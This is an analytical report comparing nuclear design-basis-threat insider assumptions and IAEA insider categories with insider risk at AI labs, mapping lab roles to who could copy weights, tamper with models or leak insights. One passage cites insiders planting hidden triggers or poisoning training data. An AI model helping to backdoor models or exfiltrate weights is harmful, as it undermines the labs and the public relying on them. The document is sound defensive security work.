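# Insider assumptions in nuclear design basis threats and broad researcher access at AI labs

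## What a nuclear design basis threat assumes about insiders

A design basis threat (DBT) is the official description of the attackers that a nuclear site's security must be able to defeat. A regulator specifies the attackers' skill, equipment and tactics, and the site's owner puts up barriers, hires guards and writes plans to defeat them. The description also covers insiders, people with authorized access, authority or knowledge who could use it to harm the organisation or help others do so. Nuclear regulators assume that attackers may have an insider's help. Many features of daily life at a nuclear plant, from random drug tests to locked inner rooms, follow from that assumption.

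Companies that build advanced AI systems also worry about insiders. Hundreds of their researchers routinely work with files and computing systems that a rival or hostile government would like to steal or sabotage, and cloud providers, contractors and partner firms have access too. Nuclear regulators have dealt with insider threats for decades, and their rules could serve as a model. Whether those rules would suit AI companies depends on what the regulators assume about insiders and what they require plants to do about them.

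### What a DBT is for, and who sets it

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants and sets their DBTs. The Department of Energy sets separate requirements for the weapons sites it owns. The civilian regulations have included DBTs since 1979, and the NRC describes them as a general account of adversaries that plants must defend against "with high assurance". One DBT, for radiological sabotage, covers attacks that could damage a reactor or its spent fuel and release radiation. It applies to power reactors and to the few fuel facilities that handle large quantities of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The other, for theft or diversion, covers the loss of that uranium or plutonium and applies only to those fuel facilities.

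The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the final rule that gave the two DBTs their present wording, explains that they describe the largest adversary a private guard force can reasonably be expected to fight off, not the worst case. Private guards mostly have access only to weapons that civilians can buy, so the commissioners thought it unreasonable to include an adversary that only an army could stop. Within that limit, NRC staff work from tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for, and intelligence and law enforcement agencies review the result.

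Edwin Lyman, a senior scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in the trade journal NEI Magazine in early 2010 that the revised DBT fell far short of the threat that the intelligence agencies considered credible. Gregory Jaczko, the one commissioner who voted against parts of the 2007 rule, complained in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2007) that the agency had "no publicly available criteria" for deciding which adversary traits to include. His colleague Edward McGaffigan replied to outside critics that a much larger attacking force would have to train together, and that the police or an alert public would probably notice. That is a fair point about outsiders, but it is weaker for employees, who already have a reason to meet every day.

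The dispute affects how to read the insider clauses. A DBT sets the limit of the plant owner's duty, beyond which the government is responsible, so the insiders it describes are the ones a plant must be able to handle. The NRC did not present these insiders as an estimate of how many people a capable adversary could recruit.

### Why the public text is general

The public rule is short and contains almost no numbers. It does not state how many attackers a plant must face, how large a vehicle bomb may be or how many insiders may help. The NRC keeps those details in adversary characteristics documents and accompanying guides, which are either classified or Safeguards Information, a legal category for security details that only people with a need to know may see. It does this partly because the details would help an attacker plan, and partly because staff can then update the guidance after a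 threat review without rewriting the regulation, as long as the changes stay within the scope of the public text.

Several members of the public called this secret rulemaking. They pointed out that the NRC had shown draft guidance to the industry's representative. The NRC confirmed this and said it had also shown the drafts to the states of New Jersey and Illinois. It answered that the public text contains everything that legally binds a plant, and that the guidance only describes ways to comply. That may be legally correct, but anyone hoping to copy the approach elsewhere can find only the kinds of insider in the public text, because the number of insiders is secret.

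### Two insiders in one rule

The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the design basis threats in 10 CFR 73.1, "Purpose and scope". Each one begins with a determined violent assault from outside and lists the attackers' attributes. The attackers have military training, are willing to kill or die, and know which equipment to hit. They have automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. They also have "knowledgeable inside assistance", which may be active, passive or both. Passive assistance means providing information, while active assistance includes letting attackers in or out, disabling alarms and communications, or joining the violence. Each design basis threat also has a separate entry, at the same level as the external assault, that reads only "An internal threat".

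A plant could be prepared for one of these assumptions but not the other. When the insider helps outside attackers, the guards still face a visible attack, but the insider has made it more likely to succeed by telling the attackers where to go or by switching something off before they arrive. A plant can respond by ensuring that no one person can switch off too much. NRC (2009), the rule that overhauled reactor security, required the two alarm stations at each plant to have equivalent functions, so that no single act within the DBT could disable the key functions of both. This protects against an insider operating one alarm station as well as against a bomb.

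An insider can do damage without any outside attackers. If an operator with a grievance, or one who is being extorted, damages a safety system during an ordinary shift, no fence alarm sounds and the guards have nobody to repel. The NRC's *Insider Mitigation Program* (2022), the agency's current guide for plants, stresses that such a person can pick the most vulnerable target and the best moment, and can manipulate systems in ways that are hard to detect. The guide's first edition (2009) adds that a plant may be unable to tell whether tampering or an ordinary fault caused an incident. Armed force is of little use against this kind of threat. Knowing the staff well helps, as does arranging the plant so that no one person has enough access to cause a disaster.

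The NRC also had to decide who counts as an insider. During the 2007 rulemaking, a commenter wanted the rule to cover police and National Guard troops who might assist an attack. The NRC refused because these people are not part of the plant's workforce, fall outside its authority and do not enter the protected area unescorted. If an adversary had infiltrated a police unit, the plant should treat that officer as an external attacker. The DBT therefore defines insiders by employment and unescorted access, so even an armed officer stationed at the gate every day can count as an outsider.

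### From one informant to an open number

The DBT used to assume a much smaller insider threat. According to Lyman's account in NEI Magazine, the DBT of the 1990s had hardly changed since the 1970s. It assumed one team of three attackers helped by a single passive insider, who could give them information about the plant but took no part in the assault. Conventional wisdom at the time held that intelligence agencies would detect any conspiracy of more than a few people and that terrorists did not want to die. In the mock attacks of the period, nearly half of plant sites still failed to stop the three-person team from destroying a full set of critical equipment, even though managers knew the date months ahead.

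Lyman's baseline does not quite match the regulation then in force, which already allowed for an insider in an active role. The NRC insisted in 2007 that active assistance had long been part of the DBTs. Both may be right if the protected details of the 1990s narrowed a broad public clause to a single informant. If so, the public wording of the DBTs, past or present, may not be a reliable guide to what they assume about insiders.

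The attacks of September 11, 2001 invalidated the old assumptions because they involved 19 hijackers in four coordinated teams, all prepared to die. In January 2003 the NRC ordered plants to tighten how they grant access. On April 29, 2003 it ordered them to defend against a stronger DBT and, as part of that, to address the insider threat. In 2005 Congress told the agency to revise the DBT regulation itself and to consider twelve factors, including the potential for help in an attack from "several persons employed at the facility". The NRC could reject that possibility after considering it.

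The resulting 2007 rule changed the insider wording in four places.

| Provision | Before 2007 | Since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Insider who assists an assault (both DBTs) | "a knowledgeable individual" in a passive role, an active role or both | "knowledgeable inside assistance", active, passive or both |
| Internal threat, sabotage | "an insider, including an employee (in any position)" | "An internal threat" |
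| Internal threat, theft | "An individual, including an employee (in any position)" | "An internal threat" |
| Insiders conspiring, theft | "A conspiracy between individuals in any position" | No equivalent entry |

The old and new versions of the rule describe insiders' roles in nearly the same way, listing active and passive help with the same examples. The main difference is in the number of insiders. The old text referred to an "individual", and the NRC wrote that it had removed the word to gain flexibility in defining how many people might be involved. The NRC can now set that number at two or five in protected guidance without changing the rule. It can also leave the number at one, and the public has no way to check.

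The loss of the conspiracy entry is harder to judge. Under the old theft rule, fuel facilities explicitly had to expect employees who conspire, with detailed knowledge of the site or with aids such as substitute material and false documents. In 2007 the NRC replaced that paragraph with one on vehicle bombs, and its explanation of the change discusses only the bomb. The phrase "An internal threat" is broad enough to include a group of conspirators, and the agency described its insider changes as an expansion. Still, readers of the current regulation can infer that there may be several insiders only because it doesn't limit the number to one.

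### The controls that answer the assumption

A DBT describes the adversary, and other rules set out the defence. Against insiders, those rules rely on three kinds of control. Vetting checks whether a person is trustworthy enough to have access, both before they get it and afterwards. Two-person rules keep anyone from being alone with something sensitive. Limits on access to vital areas keep most people away from the most important equipment.

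The last of these depends on the layout of a plant, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (§ 73.55) prescribes. A barrier surrounds the protected area, which contains vital areas with their own barriers. The vital areas hold the equipment whose loss could endanger the public, so anyone trying to reach it must pass at least two barriers. The control room, the spent fuel pool and the central alarm station are always vital areas. In normal conditions, plants may give unescorted access to vital areas only to people whose duties require it. § 73.55 requires a two-person rule in these areas only in response to a credible threat.

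Paragraph (b)(9) of § 73.55 requires every power reactor to run an insider mitigation program that combines these controls. The program must monitor the trustworthiness and reliability of each person with unescorted access, both initially and for as long as the access lasts. It must also use several layers of defence to guard against an insider seriously damaging the reactor core or spent fuel. It draws on four programs that plants must run anyway: access authorization (the NRC's term for the vetting decision), fitness for duty (which covers drugs, alcohol and impairment), cyber security, and physical protection. The 2022 guide, citing the April 2003 order, lists the minimum for everyone with unescorted access: a security determination, initial and random substance testing, medical and psychological assessment, a supervisor's review at least once a year, and periodic reinvestigation. The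 NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, may soon loosen parts of this regime.

The NRC explains the combination most simply in the 2009 edition of the guide, which treats threat as a function of intent and capability. Vetting and observation address intent by trying to find the person who might do harm. Barriers, access lists and cyber controls limit capability, and they still work when vetting has missed someone. Neither set of measures is enough alone. The NRC warns that if a plant lets a person of doubtful conduct keep unescorted access, only physical measures such as searches and patrols are left to stop that person.

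### What an AI lab has to protect

An AI lab's most concentrated asset is its model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The training systems are the computing clusters, code and data that produce the weights, and a person who can alter them may be able to corrupt a model before anyone uses it. Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, and they exist in code, documents and people's heads.

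Both DBTs have rough counterparts at AI labs, in the theft of weights or insights and the sabotage of training. The distinction between an insider who helps attackers and one who acts without them also applies as well to a lab as to a reactor. But the physical facts differ a great deal. When a power plant wanted to test fuel containing plutonium, the NRC waived several theft precautions, partly because each fuel assembly was over 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds. Weights are a file, which an insider can copy while leaving the original in place. In 2007 the NRC added cyber attacks by internal and external adversaries to the DBT, but it lists only changing or destroying data, blocking access and stopping equipment. It doesn't list copying data, which may account for an AI lab's entire loss.

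The larger difficulty is that the nuclear scheme depends on plant operators being able to specify which duties require entry to a vital area and keep everybody else out. At an AI lab, research consists of using the weights and training systems, so hundreds of people have a good reason to be in the equivalent of a vital area every day. It is unclear how far the nuclear assumptions and controls can carry over to such a place.

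## Passive, active and colluding insiders, and where the categories blur

The American design basis threat rule gives examples of active and passive inside help but doesn't define either term. The NRC defines both in the glossary of its 2022 guide to insider mitigation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises its member states on nuclear security, gives a fuller set of definitions in *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020). The IAEA guide does not bind states, though NRC staff considered it when they revised their own. The two agencies mostly agree, but some of their differences matter for an AI lab.

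### Access, authority and knowledge

For the IAEA, an insider is anyone with authorized access to nuclear facilities, activities or sensitive information who could commit a malicious act or help someone else commit one. Such a person has at least one of three advantages over an outsider:

- **Access** is permission to be near equipment or material, or to log in to a computer system, including from a distance.
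- **Authority** is the power to carry out operations and to direct other employees.
- **Knowledge** ranges from a rough idea of how the site works to an expert's understanding of how to defeat its protections.

An insider may pose a threat even with little physical access to a facility. The IAEA gives the example of a headquarters manager who can rarely enter one but could issue a counterfeit delivery order to an outside location.

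An insider can have any rank or employer. The IAEA asks states to consider vendors, contractors, inspectors and first responders with periodic access as potential insiders, whereas the NRC treats police and National Guard troops at a plant's gate as outsiders. The IAEA's broader definition fits an AI lab better, because cloud staff and partner firms have access there too.

The IAEA's slide set *Cyber Insider Threat* (2024) uses the same three advantages to explain why insiders have unusual opportunities to attack through computer systems. At an AI lab, access might be permission to read the weights or start a training run, and authority might be the power to approve a code change. Knowledge helps an insider reach the target, as it does at a reactor, but at a lab it can also be the target.

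### How the two agencies divide insiders

| Category | IAEA | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Knowingly gives another adversary information for a malicious act and takes no other part | Gives, or tries to give, relevant information about the plant to anyone with no need to know it |
| Active | Uses stealth or deceit to carry out or assist a malicious act, for example by stealing material, opening doors, or disabling or ignoring alarms | Acts directly, from inside the protected area, to assist an attack, for example by opening a door, creating a diversion or joining in the planning |
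| Active and violent | Is also willing to use force against people | Harms equipment, guards or staff to stop them from working, or ties up the plant's response |
| Unwitting | Means no harm; an adversary exploits the person without their awareness | No glossary entry |
| Coerced | Acts knowingly, under pressure such as blackmail | No glossary entry, though the guide mentions extortion |
| Colluding | Cooperates with another insider or an outside attacker | No glossary entry |

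The IAEA's passive insider must be helping another adversary, while under the NRC's definition giving information to the wrong person is enough, whether or not an attack follows. The agencies also mean different things by violence. An employee who quietly wrecks a pump to stop it from running is violent in the NRC's sense but not in the IAEA's, because nobody was hurt.

The IAEA uses "collusion" for any malicious cooperation with insiders or outsiders. Colluding insiders are the narrower case of two or more insiders who knowingly work together. The IAEA acknowledges that writing enough test scenarios for them is hard, because staff with different access, authority and knowledge can combine in so many ways. It suggests testing the measures that make collusion difficult, such as dividing up areas and duties.

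The IAEA offers these categories for writing adversary profiles, including those in a design basis threat, and for building test scenarios. They also affect how a plant responds. The IAEA expects a passive insider to stop helping if exposure becomes likely. An active, non-violent insider may risk setting off an alarm but probably won't risk being identified as the culprit, and will stop if challenged. Security staff should treat a violent insider like an armed intruder.

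### Four hard cases

If a guard describes patrol times to people he knows are planning an attack, both the IAEA and the NRC would call him a passive insider. If he reveals them while complaining about his shifts to a stranger who happens to be scouting the plant, the IAEA would call him unwitting. The NRC definition doesn't mention intent, so read literally, it makes him a passive insider as soon as he tells someone with no need to know. If he knows about the attack and also advises the attackers on which night to come, he is still only talking, which fits the IAEA's passive category, but the NRC lists planning as active help. The NRC definition also requires an active insider to be inside the protected area, where few people would plan an attack, though its staff probably did not mean the label to depend on where the conversation took place.

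A technician tricked into plugging in an infected device performs the same physical act as a saboteur. The IAEA does not count her as active or passive, because it applies those words only to people who act with awareness and intent. It gives the similar example of an employee who clicks a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source. A background check cannot find the technician, because she has nothing to hide, and the threat of punishment cannot deter her. Training, rules on which devices can enter, and technical blocks on the ones that do may help.

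If someone threatens the technician's family instead, she knows what she is doing. The IAEA lists coercion as a motive, along with money, ideology, revenge and ego, so she becomes an adversary even though she is unwilling. Vetting works a little better here because it can turn up debts or secrets that a blackmailer might use, but it cannot find a threat that nobody has made yet. The IAEA also recommends awareness programs that encourage staff to report intimidation. These suit coerced insiders particularly well, since many would presumably welcome a safe way out.

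An engineer notices a colleague's theft and keeps quiet. She has not passed on information, opened a door or disabled anything. Yet the IAEA counts ignoring an alarm as active help, so doing nothing can count as active help when the person's job is to respond. If she agreed with the thief to stay silent, they are colluding. If she is afraid, fond of the colleague or unsure of what she saw, her silence weakens the defences, but she is not a conspirator. The thief benefits equally in both cases, so a control that relies on her noticing theft has to allow for both. To encourage reporting by people who are not colluding, the IAEA wants managers to stress the duty to report and to protect those who do from discipline. Nuclear plants must train staff to report suspicious behaviour. At an AI lab with no duty to report, it is harder to call her silence a breach.

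The researcher who memorises a training method and then changes jobs is the hardest of the four to classify. She learned the method by doing her work, and by the time she uses it she no longer has access. The IAEA defines an insider as a person *with* authorized access, which seems to exclude her once she leaves. INSA's *Categories of Insider Threats*, from an American association of intelligence and security organisations, would include her, because its definition covers anyone who "has, or once had" access. But a reactor engineer who moves to another plant also takes years of know-how, and nobody treats that as a security failure. The researcher may think she is doing the same and wish her old employer no harm.

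For staff who leave, the IAEA recommends cancelling their access, having them sign a non-disclosure agreement, and changing passwords and encryption keys. Once a password is changed, remembering the old one is useless. An AI lab has no similar way to make a remembered training method useless, so of these measures, only the non-disclosure agreement addresses what a departing researcher knows about it.

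### The argument that passive help is worse at a lab

The researcher's case suggests a general mismatch between the nuclear categories and AI labs. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A passive insider only provides information.
2. The disasters that the NRC's design basis threats are about are physical: a release of radiation, or the loss of highly enriched uranium or plutonium.
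3. Information alone causes neither. Someone must use it at the site, and the site's defences can still stop that person.
4. Some of an AI lab's most valuable assets are themselves information.
5. Once an insider has passed on such information, the thief has the asset, and nobody needs to come to the site.
6. Therefore a passive insider can complete a theft at a lab, but at a reactor can only make someone else's attack easier.

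The third step has good support in the nuclear rules. The attackers in the design basis threat know enough to find the equipment they need, and the NRC explained in 2007 that they could have learned it from an insider. Plants must therefore be able to defeat attackers who have inside information. They can also make leaked information outdated by changing patrol times or door codes. The IAEA says the response to a passive insider should depend on whether detection comes when the person obtains the information, when they pass it on or when an investigation ends. At a plant, discovery at any of those points may leave time to prepare for an attack, but once a lab learns that a rival has its training method, it is too late to prevent the loss.

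Nuclear security has always protected secrets as well as material. The IAEA lists sensitive information among the things that a thief may want. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats*, a study of insiders in nuclear command and control, quotes the US Insider Threat Task Force, which counts the theft of proprietary information as a harm in its own right. The second step still holds because it concerns the design basis threats, whose theft scenario covers only nuclear material. Labs can therefore borrow from other parts of nuclear practice, such as need-to-know rules, without inventing a new doctrine.

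The fifth step is more open to objection, because a training method is useless to a thief without computing power or skilled staff. That probably rules out most small-time thieves, but it does not help much against a rival company or a government, which may have both and can do the remaining work in its own buildings, out of the lab's reach. At a reactor, by contrast, the attackers have to return to the site to use what they know.

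The strength of the argument then depends on the fourth step and on which assets count as information in the relevant sense. The answer differs for insights, weights and the integrity of a model.

### Algorithmic insights

The argument holds for algorithmic insights, at least those a person can remember. A researcher can explain over dinner why a certain training recipe works, and no computer system will record the conversation. The passive insider needs only a listener who can use the idea, not an inside accomplice or an outside attacker.

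Many insights are too detailed to carry out in memory. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. Its example is a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including software for advanced training. No one could memorize that much, so an insider who wants the whole codebase has to copy files, which makes the theft active and gives the lab a chance to notice. The damage a purely passive insider can do therefore depends on how much of a lab's lead lies in a few short ideas and how much in the accumulated detail of making them work. Outsiders cannot easily judge this, and the answer may change from one year to the next.

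The lab's best chance to act also comes much earlier than a plant's. Of the IAEA's three moments for catching a passive insider, only the first comes before the loss, and at that moment the insider looks like any researcher reading a document at work. So the lab has to decide in advance who may read what, which hinders research because people there make progress by reading each other's work.

### Model weights

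Model weights are information too, but a large model has many billions of them, too many for anyone to memorise or describe. To steal them, an insider has to copy a file or open a way for someone else to copy it. Both are acts, so the insider is active and the argument for a mismatch fails.

Applying the nuclear wording literally could misclassify a theft of model weights. An employee who sends the weights to a friend has "provided information" to a person with no need to know, which matches the NRC's definition of a passive insider almost exactly. A lab should classify the theft by what the insider had to do to the system, and keep the passive label for help such as describing where the weights are and who can reach them. As at a reactor, someone would still have to get past the defences to use that help.

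Leaking a password falls between passive and active insider help. The employee has only provided information, but the recipient can now act with that employee's permissions. A lab that catches the leak in time can cancel the password, much as a nuclear site can change a leaked patrol schedule, but it can't make a leaked training method secret again.

Some nuclear expectations about active insiders do not carry over to AI labs, even where the category fits. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt theft, in which an insider takes a significant amount at once, from protracted theft, in which the insider removes small amounts over a long period. An insider could steal model weights either way. A nuclear site can detect protracted theft by measuring its stock and finding some missing, but copying a lab's files leaves the originals in place. Physical delay measures also help less, because an insider may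 already have the credentials to get past them. For computer systems, the IAEA recommends relying on prevention, and even more on detection and response.

The IAEA also regards an active, non-violent insider as neutralised once the plant has identified the person. That makes sense while the uranium is still on site, or in a car that police can stop. Identifying someone who has already sent model weights abroad may lead to an arrest, but it doesn't remove the copies abroad. An insider who plans to leave the country may not mind being identified afterwards, so a lab has less reason to expect that the prospect of exposure will stop non-violent insiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of AI risks, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no public record of how such thieves behave.

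### Tampering and misuse

The reactor comparison works well for tampering with a model, because tampering always requires someone to change the data, code or weights. An insider who does this is active in the ordinary nuclear sense. Telling an outsider how the training system works may help a saboteur, but the model doesn't change until someone acts. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research program on hidden triggers in AI models, says insiders could tamper with models by planting such triggers or poisoning the training data. It adds that insiders can do this without the elaborate intrusions that outsiders need.

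Two of the blurred cases reappear, however. A researcher may load a dataset in good faith after an outsider has corrupted it, and so carry out the tampering as an unwitting insider. A reviewer may see a suspicious change and approve it anyway. If the reviewer does this on purpose, it resembles the IAEA's example of an ignored alarm, so "always active" has to include deliberate failures to act.

Classifying insiders as violent or nonviolent is of little use at AI labs. Sabotage that halts a training run resembles violence under the NRC's test because it stops equipment from working. A change that gives the model a hidden flaw but leaves it running normally does not meet that description, although it could do more harm. The IAEA defines violence as force against people, which would rarely apply to either kind of sabotage.

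Insiders at labs can also do harm without stealing or sabotaging anything. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that employees or contractors could use a company's advanced internal models to help develop biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Such an insider is plainly active, but a search for missing files or damaged systems would not reveal the misuse. The design basis threats have no close counterpart to this misuse, since a reactor operator who wants to do harm has to damage the reactor or steal from the site.

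### Which categories carry over

An AI lab can assess what an employee could do by looking at their access, authority and knowledge, just as a nuclear facility does. The distinction between witting and unwitting insiders also applies to AI labs, as does the IAEA's decision to count coerced people as witting. These categories depend on what a person knows and wants, regardless of where they work.

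The category of colluding insiders also applies to AI labs, but it matters more for some assets than others. A lab can set up its systems to require two people to copy weights or change a model, so an insider would need an accomplice to do either. A researcher can describe a method to a rival without an accomplice, because no approval system prevents it.

The active category should expand to cover copying, altering and misusing a model. It should also drop the NRC's condition that the insider be inside the protected area, because a researcher can do all of these things from home. The violent category is mostly unnecessary, except for physical attacks on staff or data centres.

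Labs have to split the passive category in two. Some passive insiders tell attackers about a lab's defences, and the lab can still defeat them by stopping the attackers. Others give away the asset itself, and a lab should rank them with its active thieves. This second group also has to include people who have left the lab, for as long as what they remember is worth stealing.

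## Which AI lab jobs could do what: mapping roles to insider categories

To use the insider categories, a lab needs to know which of its jobs fall into each one. American nuclear regulations have included a procedure for this since 1980. The procedure starts with jobs and turns to people only afterward, so a lab could copy it without investigating anyone.

### How a fuel facility lists its dangerous jobs

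The procedure is in 10 CFR 11.11, the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements* for access to special nuclear material. It covers companies that hold "formula quantities" of that material, which roughly means enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium to attract a bomb-maker. Ordinary power reactors run on low-enriched fuel and fall outside it. Each company had to list in its security plan every job in which one person could steal the material, or commit sabotage that would expose the public to radiation, by any of these means:

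- working alone
- cooperating with somebody who lacks the top level of access authorization
- directing or coercing anyone else to help

The list must always include every post in the security force and every job that requires unescorted access to the material, to vital areas or to alarm stations. It must also include managers who can command the guards, change security procedures, order routine movements of material or decide the routine status of vital equipment. Everyone else who needs unescorted access to the protected area goes on a second list.

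This rule belongs to *Criteria and Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations that requires a federal background investigation for the jobs on both lists. People in the dangerous jobs need a deeper investigation and must renew their authorization every five years instead of every ten. The same goes for the drivers, pilots and escorts who move the material, and for anyone who can change a shipment's schedule or route. The employer must justify each application and renewal by citing the security plan. If someone changes jobs and no longer needs the access, the employer must justify keeping it or let it lapse by a set date.

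Suppose two employees could steal material together and neither holds the top authorization. Each could then succeed by cooperating with an uncleared person, so both jobs meet the test about an uncleared helper, and the company must get at least one of the two employees cleared. Once the company has done this for every such pair, any two people who could steal material together must include someone the government has investigated in depth. Three uncleared employees might still be able to steal material, because the rule considers only one helper.

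### The same list for an AI lab

A fuel facility assesses two threats, theft and radiological sabotage. An AI lab has to assess copying weights, tampering with a model and taking algorithmic insights separately, since a job may give someone the means to do one but not the others.

What someone in a given job could do also depends on the lab's security. A study of how to protect model weights by the research organisation RAND (2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. At SL2, a model's whole development team may have access to its weights, and the lab logs what they do. RAND warns that SL2 does not cover insider threats and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

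The table below assumes a lab at about SL2, where people who work on models can read the weights directly and nobody needs a second person's approval to copy them. Each job's access is inferred from the work involved, so individual labs will differ. "Alone" means one person could complete the theft or tampering. "Help" means the person could make it easier for somebody else, for example by switching off a control. "Inform" means the person could only pass on information about the lab and its defences.

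| Role | Access and authority | Knowledge | Assets in reach | What one person could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researchers | Change the code, data and settings of large training runs; read new weights | Model design, data mix, training recipes | Weights, model integrity, insights | Alone, for all three |
| Post-training researchers | Read base weights; choose the data and feedback that shape a model's behaviour | Fine-tuning methods | Weights, model integrity, insights | Alone, for all three |
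| Inference engineers | Run weights on the machines that serve users; change the serving code | Ways to make models faster and cheaper; where copies of the weights sit | Weights, serving code, some insights | Alone for copying weights; help with tampering in training |
| Cluster and identity administrators | Control machines, storage and permissions; grant access to others | How the controls work; little research | Anything the systems hold | Alone, or help by granting access |
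| Security staff | Read logs; investigate alarms; approve exceptions | Where the defences are weak | The defences themselves | Help; alone if they can also change permissions |
| Safety researchers | Read weights to study a model's inner workings; use models without safeguards; advise on release | How models fail; test results | Weights, unrestricted models | Alone for copying and misuse; help by hiding a bad test result |
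| Product engineers | Use models through an interface; change product code; often read shared code | Product plans; whatever the shared code reveals | Insights in shared code | Alone for copying code; inform on weights |
| Executives | Seldom log in to research systems; direct staff; approve partnerships | Strategy and headline research results | Insights; anything staff will fetch for them | Alone for insights; direct others for the rest |
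| Office and IT staff | Enter meeting rooms; manage laptops and logins | Who works on what, and where | Devices, conversations | Inform or help; alone if they control researchers' accounts |
| Interns | Usually share their team's tools for a few months | One project in depth | A narrower share of their team's assets | Same as their team, where they have the same permissions |
| Departing staff | Keep their old access until the lab removes it | Everything they remember | Insights | Alone while access lasts; afterwards, alone for remembered insights |

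Most research jobs fall into the category of insiders who can act alone. At a nuclear fuel facility, everyone in these jobs would need the deeper background investigation. The nuclear rule is based on the assumption that the dangerous jobs are a manageable share of the workforce, but at a lab like this one they may be most of it.

That is partly a result of the tools. RAND points out that most uses of weights don't require flexible read access. Many existing workflows give users full access anyway, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model. An inference engineer or safety researcher could do the same job through a more restricted interface, which would move them from "alone" to "help" in the table. A fuel facility has less room to restrict access this way, because some of its staff have to handle the uranium.

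Administrators and security staff are easy to overlook because few of them know how models are trained. But an administrator who can grant permissions effectively has every permission the system can give. The nuclear rule puts the whole security force on its list for a similar reason. Improving security can also create more insiders, because it takes more staff. For SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the headcount, whichever is larger. That would be 100 people at a lab of 2,000, while the same level allows only 20 people to copy the weights. The lab would not have to give all 100 the power to change controls, which is a good reason to record who has it.

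Executives are on the list under the test about directing others. A chief executive who has never logged in to a computing cluster could still tell an engineer to send a model to a supposed partner, and the engineer might do it in good faith. A senior researcher can probably do the same on a smaller scale, since a junior colleague may treat a famous scientist's request much like an order. A lab could follow the nuclear rule and list everyone with the authority to move weights, including the people who schedule transfers between data centres, who correspond fairly closely to the dispatchers and drivers in the transport rules.

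A list of jobs is least useful for algorithmic insights. Another RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a small team can keep some of these secrets to itself. But many techniques are useful only after engineers, operations staff and IT personnel have learned enough to apply them, and each extra person increases the risk of a leak.

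Some of the most important insights are short enough to pass on in conversation. Experts at the study's workshop thought that these could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For these short ideas, almost every row of the table should read "alone", including the row for office staff, who might overhear them. A lab would probably do better to list the people who know each important idea than the jobs that might expose someone to one.

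### What is public about access at labs

Reliable head counts for AI labs are hard to find. RAND's SL3 benchmark proposes limits on access to model weights, but these do not describe any lab. It would allow up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights in a system that restricts how much data can come out, up to 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to copy them.

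Much more is public about access to code. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from November, draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that anyone at OpenAI who could access its code could also see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. This was because OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. The code was dense and complicated, which may have deterred some thieves in the past, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service.

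OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It added that the monorepo does not contain all its code, nor the critical details of its models or the weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another person told Reuters that in August a senior executive had reassigned a quarter of the production engineers to improve security infrastructure.

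These accounts are mostly compatible. The sources described how much an ordinary employee could read, and OpenAI described what that employee would not find. If OpenAI is right, its product engineers cannot reach the weights through the repository, and the "alone" in their row applies only to the insights that the shared code reveals. The real disagreement is over how much those insights are worth to a rival, and outsiders cannot settle it.

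This kind of access also matters when every employee is loyal, because an outsider who controls an employee's account has the access the table lists for that employee's role. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, describes an incident earlier in the year in which researchers at the security startup Hacktron used compromised employee accounts to get from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to the monorepo in less than 72 hours. They submitted one harmless change for review and then stopped, without reading the source code or testing how much further they could go.

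Any head count also depends on which kind of access the lab counts. Far fewer people will be authorized to read weights than can physically or digitally reach a machine that processes them, a group that may include cloud staff and contractors. A lab that accurately reports only the smaller number may still mislead readers about its exposure.

### The chance of at least one hostile insider

Some simple arithmetic shows why the length of the list matters. Suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile, independently of the others. This rate is only illustrative, and the real one at AI labs could be much higher or lower. The chance that a given person is not hostile is then 0.999, and the chance that none of *n* people is hostile is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. What remains is the chance of at least one hostile insider:

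1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance for each person.

| People with access | If 1 in 1,000 is hostile | If 1 in 10,000 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

With 1,000 people on the list, the lab is more likely than not to have at least one hostile insider. Cutting the list to 100 lowers the chance to 9.5 percent, and so does keeping all 1,000 but making each person a tenth as likely to be hostile. When hostile insiders are rare, the overall chance depends almost entirely on the number of people (*n*) multiplied by the chance that each is hostile (*p*), so a tenfold reduction in either has about the same effect.

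Reducing access is easier to verify than improving vetting. A lab can check its permission system to confirm that 900 people have lost access, but it has no comparable way to confirm that better vetting has made its staff ten times more trustworthy, because hostile insiders are rare and try not to be noticed. That favours shorter access lists, although cutting access may hinder research more than better vetting would.

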